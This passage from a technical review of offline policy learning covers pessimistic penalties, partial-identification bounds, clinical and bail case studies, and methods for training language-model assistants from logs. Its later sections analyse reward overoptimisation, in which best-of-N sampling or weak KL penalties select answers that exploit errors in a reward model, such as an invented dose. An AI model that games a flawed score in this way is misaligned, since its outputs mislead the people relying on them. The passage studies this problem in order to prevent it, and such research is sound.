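In the running example, with four untreated patients, the neutral rule wrongly recommends non-treatment in about 8% of logs. Each mistake lowers survival by 30 percentage points, for an average loss of 2.5 points, while the pessimistic rule loses nothing. But if 90% of untreated severe patients would survive, the pessimistic rule would still always treat and would lose 30 points, whereas the neutral rule would lose fewer than 2 on average. The pessimistic rule therefore has the larger worst-case loss across these two possibilities.

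One reply is that policies usually choose among many rare options, which gives the neutral rule more chances to err. In the earlier example of ten unusual treatments, the neutral rule loses about 17 points on average, while the pessimistic rule still loses nothing.

The other reply is that the two possibilities are not equally likely. If the doctors were even moderately competent, treatment was probably the better option. Pessimism, like a support constraint, therefore works best on logs of competent decisions.

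### How large should the penalty be?

A deduction based on Hoeffding's inequality should be large enough 95% of the time to bring the estimate down to the action's true value or below. A developer using conservative Q-learning cannot tell from α how likely an estimate is to be too high, because the effect of α depends on the scale of the rewards, the network and the propensities. Published medical applications have used values of α from 0.1 to 5.

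Nambiar and colleagues chose their settings by reweighted value on validation data, as is common. Poor overlap makes those values unreliable, so it can also lead to a bad choice of the penalty that is meant to guard against it.

The penalty setting β may not always need to be exact. In Jin and colleagues' simulations, when the best actions were well covered, results were similar across a wide range of β, and even a small penalty helped. Results were more sensitive to β when the algorithm that made the log used a wrong model of the rewards. In one set of simulations where coverage kept shifting between good and bad actions, a large penalty did harm. Setting β carefully seems to matter most for logs of poor or inconsistent decisions.

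### Treatments that are rare for a reason

A penalty on rare actions could also suppress a treatment that few patients need. Dialysis is rare among all hospital patients but common among those whose kidneys have failed. A penalty based on the propensity among similar patients doesn't suppress dialysis for those who need it. But a neural network shares parameters across patients, so lowering the estimated value of dialysis for the many who don't need it may also lower it for the few who do.

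Nambiar and colleagues studied treatments that were rare for another reason. They used 1.3 million visits by 71,863 people in Singapore's diabetes registry, with 13 possible actions at each visit. Doctors chose the most common action at 64% of visits and the least common at 0.01%. They made no change to treatment at 51% of the visits where long-term blood sugar was above target. The researchers suggest the cause was clinical inertia, a failure to step up treatment because of limited time or expertise. If they are right, a penalty that keeps a policy close to the log preserves the inertia.

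They address this by resampling the training data so that rare actions appear more often. In the strongest version, every action appears equally often. Resampling reduces the penalty on rare actions and gives the records of those actions more influence on the estimated values.

| Policy | Agreement with doctors | Steps up treatment when blood sugar is above target | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
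| Doctors | 100% | 40% | −6.7 |
| Conservative, α = 1 | 63% | 38% | 3.7 |
| Conservative, α = 0.1 | 51% | 58% | 5.5 |
| Conservative, equal sampling | 41% | 76% | 5.7 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 1.5% | 98% | −3.1 |

Resampling clearly made the policy less like the log, but the evidence that patients would benefit is weaker. Equal sampling scored only 0.2 higher than a smaller α, and the smaller α's scores varied by about 1.0 between training runs. Another weakness is that the values were estimated using importance weights multiplied over many visits. Ordinary Q-learning stepped up treatment at nearly every opportunity and had a poor estimated value, so stepping up more often isn't always better.

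Copying records also adds no evidence. The rarest action had only about 80 visits in the training data, and equal sampling turned them into about 60,000. If those few patients did well by chance, the network would learn the lucky result from what looks like a large sample. One guideline advises against starting a certain class of drugs in patients over 70. The resampled policy broke it at about 7% of the relevant visits, compared with 1% for the conservative policy with α = 1.

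### Policies scored in patient simulators

In most medical studies, researchers cannot check how a learned policy would really perform. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) address this in *MedGym* by training neural networks on intensive-care records to simulate individual sepsis patients. Researchers can then carry out any policy on the simulated patients and observe the result.

To test offline learning, Wang and colleagues first trained a policy by trial and error in each patient's simulator. They then used it to log five simulated stays per patient, with small random changes to the doses. Three methods learned from the logs alone: ordinary Q-learning, conservative Q-learning, and a guarded version with a further penalty on poorly supported actions. The table shows the average organ-failure score after 96 hours for 10 test patients, where lower is better. The policies that produced these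 patients' logs scored 5.16.

| Method | Trained on the patient's own log | Trained on similar patients | Trained on all other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 7.81 | 7.74 | 9.34 |
| Conservative | 6.55 | 7.57 | 6.98 |
| Guarded conservative | 5.82 | 7.00 | 7.06 |

Conservative Q-learning did better than ordinary Q-learning in all three comparisons, and again in all three when the researchers regrouped the patients and tested 15 of them. The conservative policies also stayed closest to the logged actions, while the ordinary ones differed from them most. Scores varied by about one point or more between patients, so the small gaps between methods may be due to chance.

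None of the learned policies matched the one that had produced the log, even when they learned from the same patient they would treat. This is partly because the logging policy had already practised extensively in the simulator, which left little room for improvement and rewarded methods for staying close to it. In a second set of simulators, for dangerously low blood pressure, the guarded method kept pressure above the minimum 86% of the time, compared with 78% for the type of policy used to produce the logs. This is weak evidence of improvement, because there were only 10 patients and the differences between them were large.

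The guard could also cause the problem with rare treatments described above. It measures how far a patient and dose are from the average of the whole log and penalises combinations beyond half the largest distance. An unusually sick patient on a suitable high dose could fall outside that limit, even if the log contains many similar patients.

The results hold only for the simulators. Each one learned from a single patient's record, so its response to a treatment that doctors never gave that patient is itself an extrapolation. The logs also contained everything the logging policy used to choose treatments, so the tests involved no hidden confounding. *MedGym* is good evidence that pessimism limits the damage from extrapolation, but little evidence about whether a pessimistic policy would improve on real doctors.

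### A steroid policy without such a check

In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used conservative Q-learning to choose daily steroid doses. They trained the policy on 3,070 patients and tested it on 372 from another database. They estimated the results with fitted Q-evaluation, which relies on a value model where the log lacks data. The policy scored 1.94 against the clinicians' 1.84 in the first database, and 1.82 against 1.71 in the second. The 95% intervals did not overlap in either database.

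The clinicians' score is hard to reconcile with the reported rewards. Survival earned 1 point and death −1, and 38.6% of patients in the first database died, so the average from these outcomes alone is about 0.23. The researchers also tested a reward that added small daily bonuses for improvement, but even if every patient had earned the largest bonus on all seven days, the average would be below 1.3. The reported values must be on a different scale or too high, and the narrow intervals don't account for either possibility.

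Zhang and colleagues also found that patients with higher expected returns survived more often. This shows that the value model can distinguish sicker patients from healthier ones, but not that changing their steroid doses would help.

A further problem is that the study excluded everyone without a record of steroid treatment, yet its policy recommended steroids less often than clinicians gave them. On the first day in the second database, it recommended them for 22% of patients, while clinicians gave them to 47%. The data include days without steroids but no patients who went without them throughout, and a penalty calculated from these records cannot detect that such patients are missing. Zhang and colleagues describe the policy as a source of hypotheses and call for prospective trials.

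## Bounding the value of actions the log cannot score

Pessimistic methods deduct for sampling error, so their deductions shrink as the log grows. A longer log would also correct the lucky result of the four untreated severe patients. But if the hospital requires doctors to treat every severe patient, a longer log gives no information about these patients' survival rate without treatment. The records would be the same whether that rate was 30% or 90%. Statisticians call this a failure of identification. An analyst can still work out which policy values are compatible with the records and report them as a range, which is called partial identification.

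### The range without further assumptions

The economist Charles Manski published the simplest such bounds in 1990. If an outcome must lie between 0 and 1 and nobody has observed it, it could be any value in that range.

Suppose the hospital treats all 400 severe patients, of whom 60% survive, and 90% of the 600 mild patients survive with or without treatment. A proposed policy would stop treating the 200 younger severe patients and change nothing else. The log supports 80% of the policy's recommendations, under which 540 mild patients and 120 older severe patients would survive. The log has no data on the other 20%, so those 200 patients could all die or all survive. The policy's value is therefore between 0.66 and 0.86. A larger log would make the 0.66 more precise, but the range would still be 0.20 wide.

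Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, build on this calculation. They split a policy's value into a part V_s from supported actions, which the analyst can estimate as usual, and a part from unsupported ones. If outcomes lie between ℓ and u, then

V_s + ℓ × D ≤ V(π) ≤ V_s + u × D,

where D is the policy's support divergence, 0.2 in this example. With outcomes coded from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0, plain reweighting reports one end of this range as if it were the answer.

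These bounds are hard to get wrong because they require only that the outcome has known limits and that the estimate for the supported part is sound, though a sound estimate still requires recording every confounder. But the bounds are rarely enough to decide between policies. In the example, current practice has a value of 0.78, which is inside the range, so we cannot tell from the log whether the new policy is better or worse. The worst case for an unsupported action is always the worst possible outcome, so an analyst who wants proof of improvement will never recommend an unsupported action without further assumptions.

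D counts only actions that people never took, so the bounds would use the 75% survival rate of the four untreated patients in the original log with no allowance for the small sample. An analyst can avoid this by also counting actions with very few records as unsupported, but this widens the range.

### Borrowing from similar cases

Khan and colleagues narrow the range by assuming that, under the same action, the average outcomes of two cases differ by at most L times the distance d between them. This is the same smoothness assumption used in the earlier bounds on trimming bias.

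To find the lower end of the range, the analyst looks for the outcomes of unsupported cases that would make the policy's value as small as possible without breaking the smoothness limit or contradicting the estimates for supported cases. This is a linear program, and a general-purpose solver could need a number of steps that grows as the fifth power of the number of cases. Khan and colleagues prove that it has a simple solution. Each unsupported case x gets the value

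max( ℓ, maxⱼ [ m̂(xⱼ, a) − L × d(x, xⱼ) ] ),

where j runs over the supported cases. The upper end reverses the signs and takes minimums. Unsupported cases place no useful limits on one another, because a bound that passes through a second unsupported case is never tighter than the direct one. The calculation therefore requires only the distances between pairs of cases.

Suppose doctors score severity from 0 to 10. Half of the mild patients score 2, and 95% of those survive untreated. The other half score 4, and 85% of those survive untreated. All severe patients score 6. If untreated survival changes by at most L = 0.1 per point, the patients who score 4 imply that untreated survival at a score of 6 is at least 0.85 − 0.2 = 0.65. The patients who score 2 give a weaker bound of 0.95 − 0.4 = 0.55. The table shows the result for several assumptions.

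| Assumption | Untreated survival, severe patients | Policy value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0.66 to 0.86 |
| Survival never rises with severity | 0 to 0.85 | 0.66 to 0.83 |
| L = 0.2 | 0.45 to 1 | 0.75 to 0.86 |
| L = 0.1 | 0.65 to 1 | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| L = 0.05 | 0.75 to 0.95 | 0.81 to 0.85 |

The true survival rate of untreated severe patients is 30%, which gives the policy a value of 0.72, compared with 0.78 for current practice. Stopping treatment would therefore cause 60 more deaths per 1,000 patients. All three smoothness ranges exclude the policy's true value, and with L = 0.1 even the lower end is above 0.78, which makes the policy look like a safe improvement. Only an L of at least 0.275, more than five times the change per point among the mild patients, would have allowed for the true survival rate.

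Data can show that L is too small but not that it is large enough. Here L must be at least 0.05 per point, the steepest change between supported cases. If the analyst chooses a lower value, no set of outcomes satisfies all the conditions and the method returns no range, so the mistake is visible. But the log does not limit how fast survival falls beyond the last untreated patient. Khan and colleagues therefore advise analysts, as Ma and colleagues do for trimming, to ask how much smoothness a conclusion requires. In the example, the policy is a proven improvement only if L is below 0.125. A doctor who knows that the illness becomes much more deadly once it is severe would reject that assumption.

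The assumption that survival never rises with severity is weaker, and it holds in the example. The records for mild patients are consistent with it, although again they cannot confirm it for severe ones. But the assumption lowers only the upper end of the range, so it can help rule out a bad policy but cannot justify a new one.

The choice of distance matters as much as L. When the log records many features, most cases are far from each other and the bounds become loose. Distances also mean little for categories such as diagnoses, where average outcomes can differ sharply from one to the next.

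### Tests of the smoothness bounds

Khan and colleagues first tested the method on 1,299 records from a yeast dataset, each with eight features and one of four labels. The reward was 1 for choosing the right label and 0 otherwise. The behaviour policy matched the target policy, except that it never took actions whose probability under the target policy was below 0.05. They drew 10,000 samples at each of several sizes and counted how often the range contained the true value, to within 0.01.

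| L | Samples of 1,000 | Samples of 5,000 | Samples of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 86% | 10% |
| 3 | 65% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 71% | 93% | 98% |
| No smoothness assumption | 75% | 96% | 99% |

The failures at L = 1 and L = 2 came from samples in which the fitted model broke the smoothness limit, so the method returned no range. This happened more often in larger samples, where the false assumption was easier to detect. The low figures for small samples have another cause, because they also appear in the last row, where the assumption is true by construction. The ranges do not account for sampling error, and Khan and colleagues leave confidence intervals to future work. The success at L = 5 is also less impressive than it looks, because that value lets the average outcome change from 0 to 1 when a single feature changes by 0.2.

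Their other test used 16,628 visits to Yahoo's front page for which the site had chosen the featured article at random. The researchers simulated a more selective log in which users unlikely to click saw only the more promising half of the articles. They then evaluated policies that would show all articles to some of those users. Simple extrapolation from a model overestimated the click rates. With L = 1, the smoothness ranges were 74% narrower than Manski's for the policy that departed furthest from the log and 92% narrower for the one that stayed closest. At larger values of L, the smoothness ranges consistently overlapped the confidence interval from the random data. This check would not be possible with a log of human decisions.

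Tamano uses a different assumption to get a single estimate instead of a range. Two patients, one now severe and the other mild, may have looked alike yesterday, when doctors might still have left either untreated. The method weights cases by the propensities given that earlier condition, where overlap may still hold, and uses an outcome model for today's condition. The estimate is right on average if the model's error depends only on the earlier condition and the action. In the example, the model would have to be wrong by the same amount for untreated severe patients as for untreated mild ones who had looked the same the day before. The log can't be used to check this because it contains no untreated severe patients.

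### The best worst case in pre-trial risk assessment

Once an analyst has a range for each policy, somebody must still choose between them. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and Jiang choose the policy whose worst case is best, compared with the rule already in use:

choose π to maximise the minimum over m of [ V(π, m) − V(current rule) ],

where m runs over all outcome models that fit the data and the stated assumptions. The current rule scores exactly zero, because its results are in the log. If it is among the candidates and the assumptions are true, the chosen policy is at least as good, apart from sampling error.

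They applied this to the Dane County trial, in which a fixed rule determined the contents of each risk report. The report flags a defendant as at risk of committing a new violent crime if the defendant has at least 4 points for factors such as earlier violent convictions. The trial covered 1,891 cases, and the judge saw the report in 948 of them, chosen at random. The researchers could therefore estimate how an unflagged report affected defendants with 0 to 3 points and how a flagged one affected those with 4 to 6, but nobody with 4 or more points ever had an unflagged report.

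To fill this gap, the researchers assumed that the report's effect on violent crime changes only gradually from one point total to the next. As limits on that change, they took the largest changes they observed, 0.016 for unflagged reports and 0.433 for flagged ones, and multiplied them by factors from 1 to 10. They also allowed for sampling error at 80% confidence. The bounds on the effect of removing a flag were tight because the limit for unflagged reports was small. The limit for flagged reports was so large that the bounds on adding flags for defendants with few points were almost uninformative.

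The recommended threshold also depends on how bad a new violent crime is compared with an unnecessary flag. If it is up to 7 times as bad, the method raises the threshold from 4 points to at least 6, even with the loosest smoothness limit. A threshold of 6 would remove 95% of the flags. With a multiplier of 3, the method returns to the existing threshold once a new violent crime is about 13 times as bad as an unnecessary flag. Raising the threshold is plausible because the report had no meaningful effect on violent crime except among defendants with 6 points. For those with more than 4 points, the report raised the use of cash bail by over 30 percentage points, apparently without preventing violence among those with 5.

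The limit of 0.016 is the weak point because it comes from only three comparisons, all among defendants with few points. If an unflagged report leads the judge to release people with a more violent history who then offend, the true effect could change much faster than the limit allows. Multiplying the limit by 10 allows for much of this, but the choice of 10 is arbitrary. The trial also involved only one judge.

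The researchers found no good case for changing the other parts of the system. The scores for missing court and for any new crime have six levels each, so the trial gave too little information about the effect of a different score. Some comparisons were possible for the recommendation between release on a signature and cash bail, but only three defendants with a new-crime score of 3 received a cash bail recommendation.

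The researchers also tried changing the points for each risk factor. This produced a more lenient flag under the assumption that the factors' effects add up, but a statistical test gave some evidence against that assumption. When they allowed pairs of factors to interact, the method fell back on the existing rule, which does not show that the rule is good.

On the yeast data, Khan and colleagues found that this method's ranges were 40% to 50% wider than their own method's. The ranges are wider because they allow for sampling error, which gives a stronger guarantee when the analyst is choosing a policy but is more cautious than necessary when the analyst is evaluating a single one.

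Minimax regret, which the researchers mention as an alternative, can lead to very different decisions. It minimises the largest possible loss compared with the best policy. Suppose treated severe patients survive 60% of the time and untreated survival could be anything from 0 to 1. The rule that picks the best worst case treats everyone. Minimax regret would treat 60% of them and leave 40% untreated, because the largest possible loss is then 0.24 whether untreated survival is 0 or 1. This split would allow some use of an option that people had wrongly avoided, but few hospitals would accept it without a trial.

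### Comparing lenient and strict judges

When decision-makers differ in how they treat similar cases, real outcomes can sometimes replace an assumption about those cases. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studies bail, where the log records new crimes only for defendants whom judges released. One of its strategies uses the nearly random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom release more people than others.

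Suppose a lenient and a strict judge each receive 1,000 defendants at random. The lenient judge releases 900, and 135 of them are arrested again. The strict judge releases 800, and 112 of them are arrested again. An algorithm then picks 100 of the 900 defendants the lenient judge released to detain instead, including 40 of the 135 who were arrested again. That leaves 800 released defendants and 95 repeat arrests, 15% fewer than under the strict judge at the same release rate. The comparison requires no guess about missing outcomes, because the log contains the result for everyone the algorithm would release.

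This method can evaluate only policies that detain more people than the lenient judge did. The log has no outcomes for the 100 people whom even that judge detained, so releasing everyone could lead to anywhere from 135 to 235 arrests. The result also describes a lenient judge followed by an algorithm, which may do better than the algorithm alone if the judge noticed warning signs that are missing from the file.

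In one policy simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Cutting jailing that much means releasing many people whom judges had detained, so this estimate relies more on predicted outcomes than the comparison above does. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) also used quasi-experimental methods on bail decisions with missing outcomes, and found that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it.

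The comparison depends on cases being randomly assigned to judges. If the lenient judge mostly works shifts with minor offences, the algorithm gets credit for an easier caseload. Analysts can check whether the judges' defendants have similar recorded features, but they need to know how the court assigns cases to rule out hidden differences. The comparison also assumes that judges affect crime only through the decision to release. If the lenient judge also orders closer supervision, fewer of the released defendants will offend than if another judge had released them.

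Analysts need a further assumption to learn about the people on whom the judges disagree. The lenient judge released 100 more defendants and had 23 more arrests, which suggests an arrest rate of 23% in this group. That rate is correct only if the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would. Suppose instead that the lenient judge alone would release 150 people, of whom 30 are arrested again, and the strict judge alone would release 50 others, of whom 7 are. The difference is still 23 arrests for 100 people, but the true rates are 20% and 14%. Analysts can disprove the assumption by finding a kind of defendant whom the supposedly stricter judge releases more often, but failing to find one does not prove it.

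For defendants whom every judge detains, the range for releasing them is again as wide as Manski's.

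## Assistants that answer in text

The constraints, penalties and bounds described so far require a list of possible actions, such as treating or waiting, so that an analyst can check which ones the log contains. A language-model assistant instead writes an answer, and may first call tools such as a records search or an ordering system. Almost none of the answers it could write appear word for word in the log, so developers need another way to decide which answers the log supports.

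### What counts as support for a written answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 50%, a 100-token answer has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Two doctors who give the same advice will almost never write the same paragraph. But a language model normally gives every possible answer a nonzero probability, so overlap in its weak form holds for all of them. Neither fact helps a developer tell sound advice from unsupported advice.

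Importance weights also fail. If a new model gives each token of a 200-token logged answer a probability 5% higher than the old model did, the answer's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000.

Weights multiply over a chain of tool calls, as they do over a series of treatments. Jiang and Xie show that if the weight of a single step can be as large as C, the product over H steps can reach C^H, which stays moderate only if C is at most about 1 + 1/H. Over 20 tool calls, the product can reach about a million if C = 2 but only 2.7 if C = 1.05, and keeping C that low requires a policy that hardly differs from the one in the log. Methods that estimate action values can avoid the problem when many paths lead to the same situation. This helps less with conversations, because each one has its own history.

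Developers can instead sort answers by the kind of advice they give. "No treatment is needed" and "I would hold off for now" then count as the same action. The doctors in the running example chose that action for 4 of 400 severe patients. The measured overlap depends on how the categories are drawn. A category such as "recommends medication" would hide a tenfold overdose among thousands of ordinary prescriptions.

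Another option is to compare the meanings of whole answers or single claims. Automatic similarity measures can miss small but important differences, such as 5 mg versus 50 mg.

A developer can also train a model to imitate the people in the log and use the probability it assigns to an answer as an estimated propensity. This probability depends on wording and length as well as advice, so a long explanation of standard care can be less probable than a short, harmful instruction. Like any estimated propensity, it can also be wrong for actions people rarely took.

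### Who wrote the answers in the log

Assistants learn from three main sources of data, which differ in what developers know about the behaviour policy.

| Data | Behaviour policy | Its probabilities | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions and replies by professionals | The staff | Unknown, so developers estimate them | Sometimes, such as survival or a closed case |
| Ratings of model answers | The model that wrote the answers | Exact, if the developer has that model | A rater's preference |
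| Users' reactions to a deployed model | The deployed model with its instructions and settings | Exact, if the operator keeps that version | A follow-up message, or nothing |

Logs of professionals' work can be small, and they have all the gaps described in earlier sections. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) fine-tuned a customer-service agent on about 2,000 filtered and enhanced samples of business data, then trained it further in conversations with another language model that played the customer. A simulated customer will react to any offer, but its reaction to an offer that no employee ever made is an extrapolation.

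To collect ratings, the developer usually draws two answers to the same prompt from a reference model and asks a person which is better. The developer then knows the propensities exactly, which removes one of the main obstacles to using Pessimistic Policy Learning on human logs. Answers that the model rarely gives still have few ratings. If the developer uses ratings of another company's model, the propensities are usually unknown.

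Users' reactions are plentiful but hard to interpret. *UPSHIFT* (2026) treats user satisfaction as not directly observed, and assumes that users who send feedback are, on average, trying to get an answer they will like better. But users may also send a follow-up just to move on to the next part of the task. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a model on real conversations from the WildChat collection. It compares the model's original behaviour with what the model would have done had it already seen the user's next message, and reports better results on standard tests of alignment and instruction-following. But the conversations contain users' reactions only to the original answers, not to the improved ones.

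*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) describes a method that extracts rules from users' replies and uses them to revise the original answers. If a user expresses satisfaction without a specific suggestion, the method may extract no rule. It therefore learns mostly from complaints and requests for changes, and users who leave without replying contribute nothing.

### Checking replies claim by claim

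In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) trained a support agent for a referral programme on 4,270 logged conversations. They first used another language model to split 2,760 replies by human operators into 8,680 factual claims and check each claim against the knowledge base and records available to the agent. The model verified 74.8% of the claims, but only 54.8% of the replies had no unresolved claims. About half of the unresolved claims concerned missing or incomplete customer records.

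An operator who could see the full record may well have replied correctly, but an agent that imitates the reply learns to state facts it cannot check. This resembles hidden confounding, because the operator acted on information the agent lacks.

The researchers therefore judged support one claim at a time. Let p measure how far the evidence the agent retrieved supports its claims, and c how many of the operator's verified claims its answer covers, adjusted for whether it meets the customer's need. The core of the reward is

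p × (0.3 + 0.7c).

Other reward terms encourage looking up evidence and penalise broken rules. An accurate answer earns some reward even if it shares no claim with the operator's reply. In earlier versions, an agent rewarded only for covering verified claims made unsupported statements or similar errors in 76.7% of its text answers. An agent rewarded only for accuracy did so in 24.8%, but met the customer's need less often.

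On 500 held-out conversations, an automated judge found such errors in 8.6% of the final agent's text answers, compared with 13.6% for an agent trained to imitate filtered answers from a stronger model. However, the final agent met the customer's need less often, in 71.5% of cases compared with 80.4% for the imitation-trained agent.

Stoianov and colleagues then ran a randomised test with about 17,500 conversations in each group. The share of conversations closed without a human operator rose from 63.3% with the company's older bot to 80.8% with the new agent. Repeat contact within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%, so the agent was probably not just closing unresolved cases. Experts found critical errors in 0.7% of the 722 conversation segments they reviewed.

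This is stronger evidence than any estimate from the old log, because the test recorded outcomes for the agent's own answers, including ones no operator had given. The trial was also fairly safe. The agent could hand a case to a human, and its seven tools could only read records, so an unusual chain of calls could not change a customer's account. An agent that issues refunds or orders drugs would need support for each action in the chain.

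Similarity to the operators was a poor guide to results. A version of the agent whose reward included matching the operators' answer templates won 74.2% of offline comparisons with the final agent, excluding ties. But in a live trial, it closed 78.6% of conversations without an operator, compared with 84.4% for the final agent.

Verifying an assistant's claims also doesn't show that the log supports the action it recommends. A medical assistant might correctly quote a textbook while recommending a treatment that no doctor in the log gave to similar patients. Checking the quotation provides no evidence about how those patients would fare with that treatment.

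### How best-of-N sampling finds errors in a score

Developers who have ratings of model answers usually fit a reward model, which gives a score r̂ to any answer. They often assume that a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))),

where r is the true reward. The reward model is an outcome model like those in earlier sections, so it can be badly wrong about answers unlike the rated ones.

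A simple way to use the score is best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the reference model and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose about half of the reference model's answers are good, with a true quality of 0.8, and about half are weak, with a true quality of 0.4. The reward model scores both kinds correctly. But one answer in 1,000 is flawed, such as a confident treatment plan with an invented dose, and gets a score of 1 despite a true quality of 0.

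| Answers drawn | Chance of at least one flawed answer | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.93 | 0.29 |

Whenever a flawed answer is among those drawn, it gets the highest score and is selected. Picking the top-scoring answer from a small number improves quality, but as more answers are drawn, the score keeps rising while true quality collapses. An ordinary test would hardly reveal the problem, because the score is exactly right for 999 answers in 1,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this pattern, known as reward overoptimisation, in 2023, and later work has looked for ways to prevent it.

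Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive how far best-of-N can fall short. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the reference model's answers, and let R be the largest possible reward. To measure coverage, they use the average ratio between the probabilities that a good comparison policy π* and the reference model give to the comparison policy's answers:

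C(π*) = E_{y∼π*}[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

If N is large enough, the loss compared with π* is at most a constant times

R × C(π*) × ln(R/ε) / N + √(N ε²).

The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows, because a larger sample also contains more of the rare answers on which the score may be wrong. In the example, ε² is 0.001, so the second term is 0.13 for 16 answers and 1, the whole range of the reward, for 1,000. The researchers also prove that the loss does grow this way for some problems. The best N depends on the prompt, and a developer may have no way of knowing it.

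### Why a penalty for leaving the reference model may fail

Developers can also train the language model itself to earn a high score. They usually subtract a penalty from the score, equal to β times the model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model. The same kind of penalty can keep a policy close to the log. As before, the best policy multiplies each original probability by an exponential and rescales. The exponential is exp(r̂/β), where r̂ is the answer's estimated score. A high enough score can therefore outweigh the penalty for a very rare answer. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the best policy can multiply the odds of one answer relative to another by up to about 485 million.

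In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that this penalty is too weak to account for uncertainty in the score. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, but the possible error in a policy's average score grows with the square root of its coverage coefficient C. If a policy switches from always giving a one-in-a-thousand answer to always giving a one-in-a-million answer, the penalty doubles, while the bound on the error rises about 32-fold.

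They recommend adding a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which equals (C − 1)/2 and therefore tracks the possible error. In the example, the two penalties are similar for a policy that always gives good answers, at about 0.7β for Kullback–Leibler and 0.5β for chi-squared. For a policy that always gives the flawed answer, they are 6.9β and about 500β. The best policy under the chi-squared penalty alone is

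π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × max(0, (r̂(x, y) − λ)/β),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. An answer's probability now rises in proportion to its score above λ, instead of exponentially. The table shows how often each policy would give the flawed answer.

| β | Kullback–Leibler penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.05 | 9.9% | 0.6% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 1.2% |

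Both penalties work well with β = 0.1, but a β that is too small does less harm with the chi-squared penalty. That penalty treats a rare answer the same way whether its high score is correct or wrong, so it would also hold back a real improvement that the reference model seldom produces.

### Results for the coverage-based methods

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on rated pairs without a separate reward model, treating β ln(π/π_ref) as the reward implied by the policy. Chi-squared preference optimisation replaces ln z with z + ln z, where z = π/π_ref, and limits extreme values. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that with n rated pairs and a suitable β, the loss compared with any policy π* shrinks as √(C(π*)/n). As with pessimism in general, the data need to cover only the policy one hopes to match.

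The guarantee is limited in practice because it contains the factor e^(2R), which is about 22,000 when rewards range from 0 to 5, and because it relies on the rating formula above. For more general preferences, the researchers construct two problems in which the ratings cover a best policy well, but any learning method must do poorly on at least one, however many ratings it has.

They tested the method on summaries of online posts, using a language model with one billion parameters. The table gives each trained model's win rate against a baseline, as judged by GPT-4o.

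| β | Passes through the data | Chi-squared | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

In the first row, which uses standard settings, the difference is within the noise. But the new method fails less badly when training goes on too long or the penalty is too small. The experiment used one small model on one task, with three runs per setting.

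Huang, Block and colleagues apply the chi-squared formula when the system answers, without further training. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, draws answers from the reference model, estimates λ from their scores, and accepts each answer with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds λ. For a fixed β, its performance stays at or above a guaranteed level however many answers it draws. It achieves the smallest possible loss in their setting, about √(C(π*) ε²), which best-of-N cannot do in general even with an ideal N.

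In one experiment, a small language model called Phi-3-Mini answered school maths problems. The researchers compared the algorithm with best-of-N at N = 8,192.

| Reward model's parameters | Change in accuracy, best-of-N | Change in accuracy, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Best-of-N hurt performance only with the smallest reward model, and the methods performed similarly with the two largest. The comparison also favors the pessimistic method, because the researchers used its best β. They expect larger differences on tasks where quality varies more than in maths, where an answer is either right or wrong.

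### A language model that imitates intensive-care doctors

Best-of-N can also keep a treatment policy close to what clinicians do. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, trained such a policy on data from 4,043 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, the database also used for the AI Clinician. Every four hours, a language model with four billion parameters takes 20 measurements as labelled text and outputs two digits, one for the vasopressor level and one for the fluid level. The researchers trained it to imitate what clinicians gave next. Because they allow only valid digits, they can calculate the exact probability of each of the 25 actions without adding up the probabilities of many wordings of the same advice.

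A separate value model, the critic, learned from patients' survival by a form of implicit Q-learning. At each step, the system draws eight proposals from the language model. It discards those for which the critic's two value estimates differ too much, unless that would leave none, and picks the remaining proposal with the highest value. Another language model then writes an explanation, which cannot affect the dose.

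The final policy has an exact formula. Rank the actions by the critic's preference, and let F(a) be the total probability of proposing action a or anything ranked below it. Let F⁻(a) be the same total without a itself. Then

π_N(a) = F(a)^N − F⁻(a)^N.

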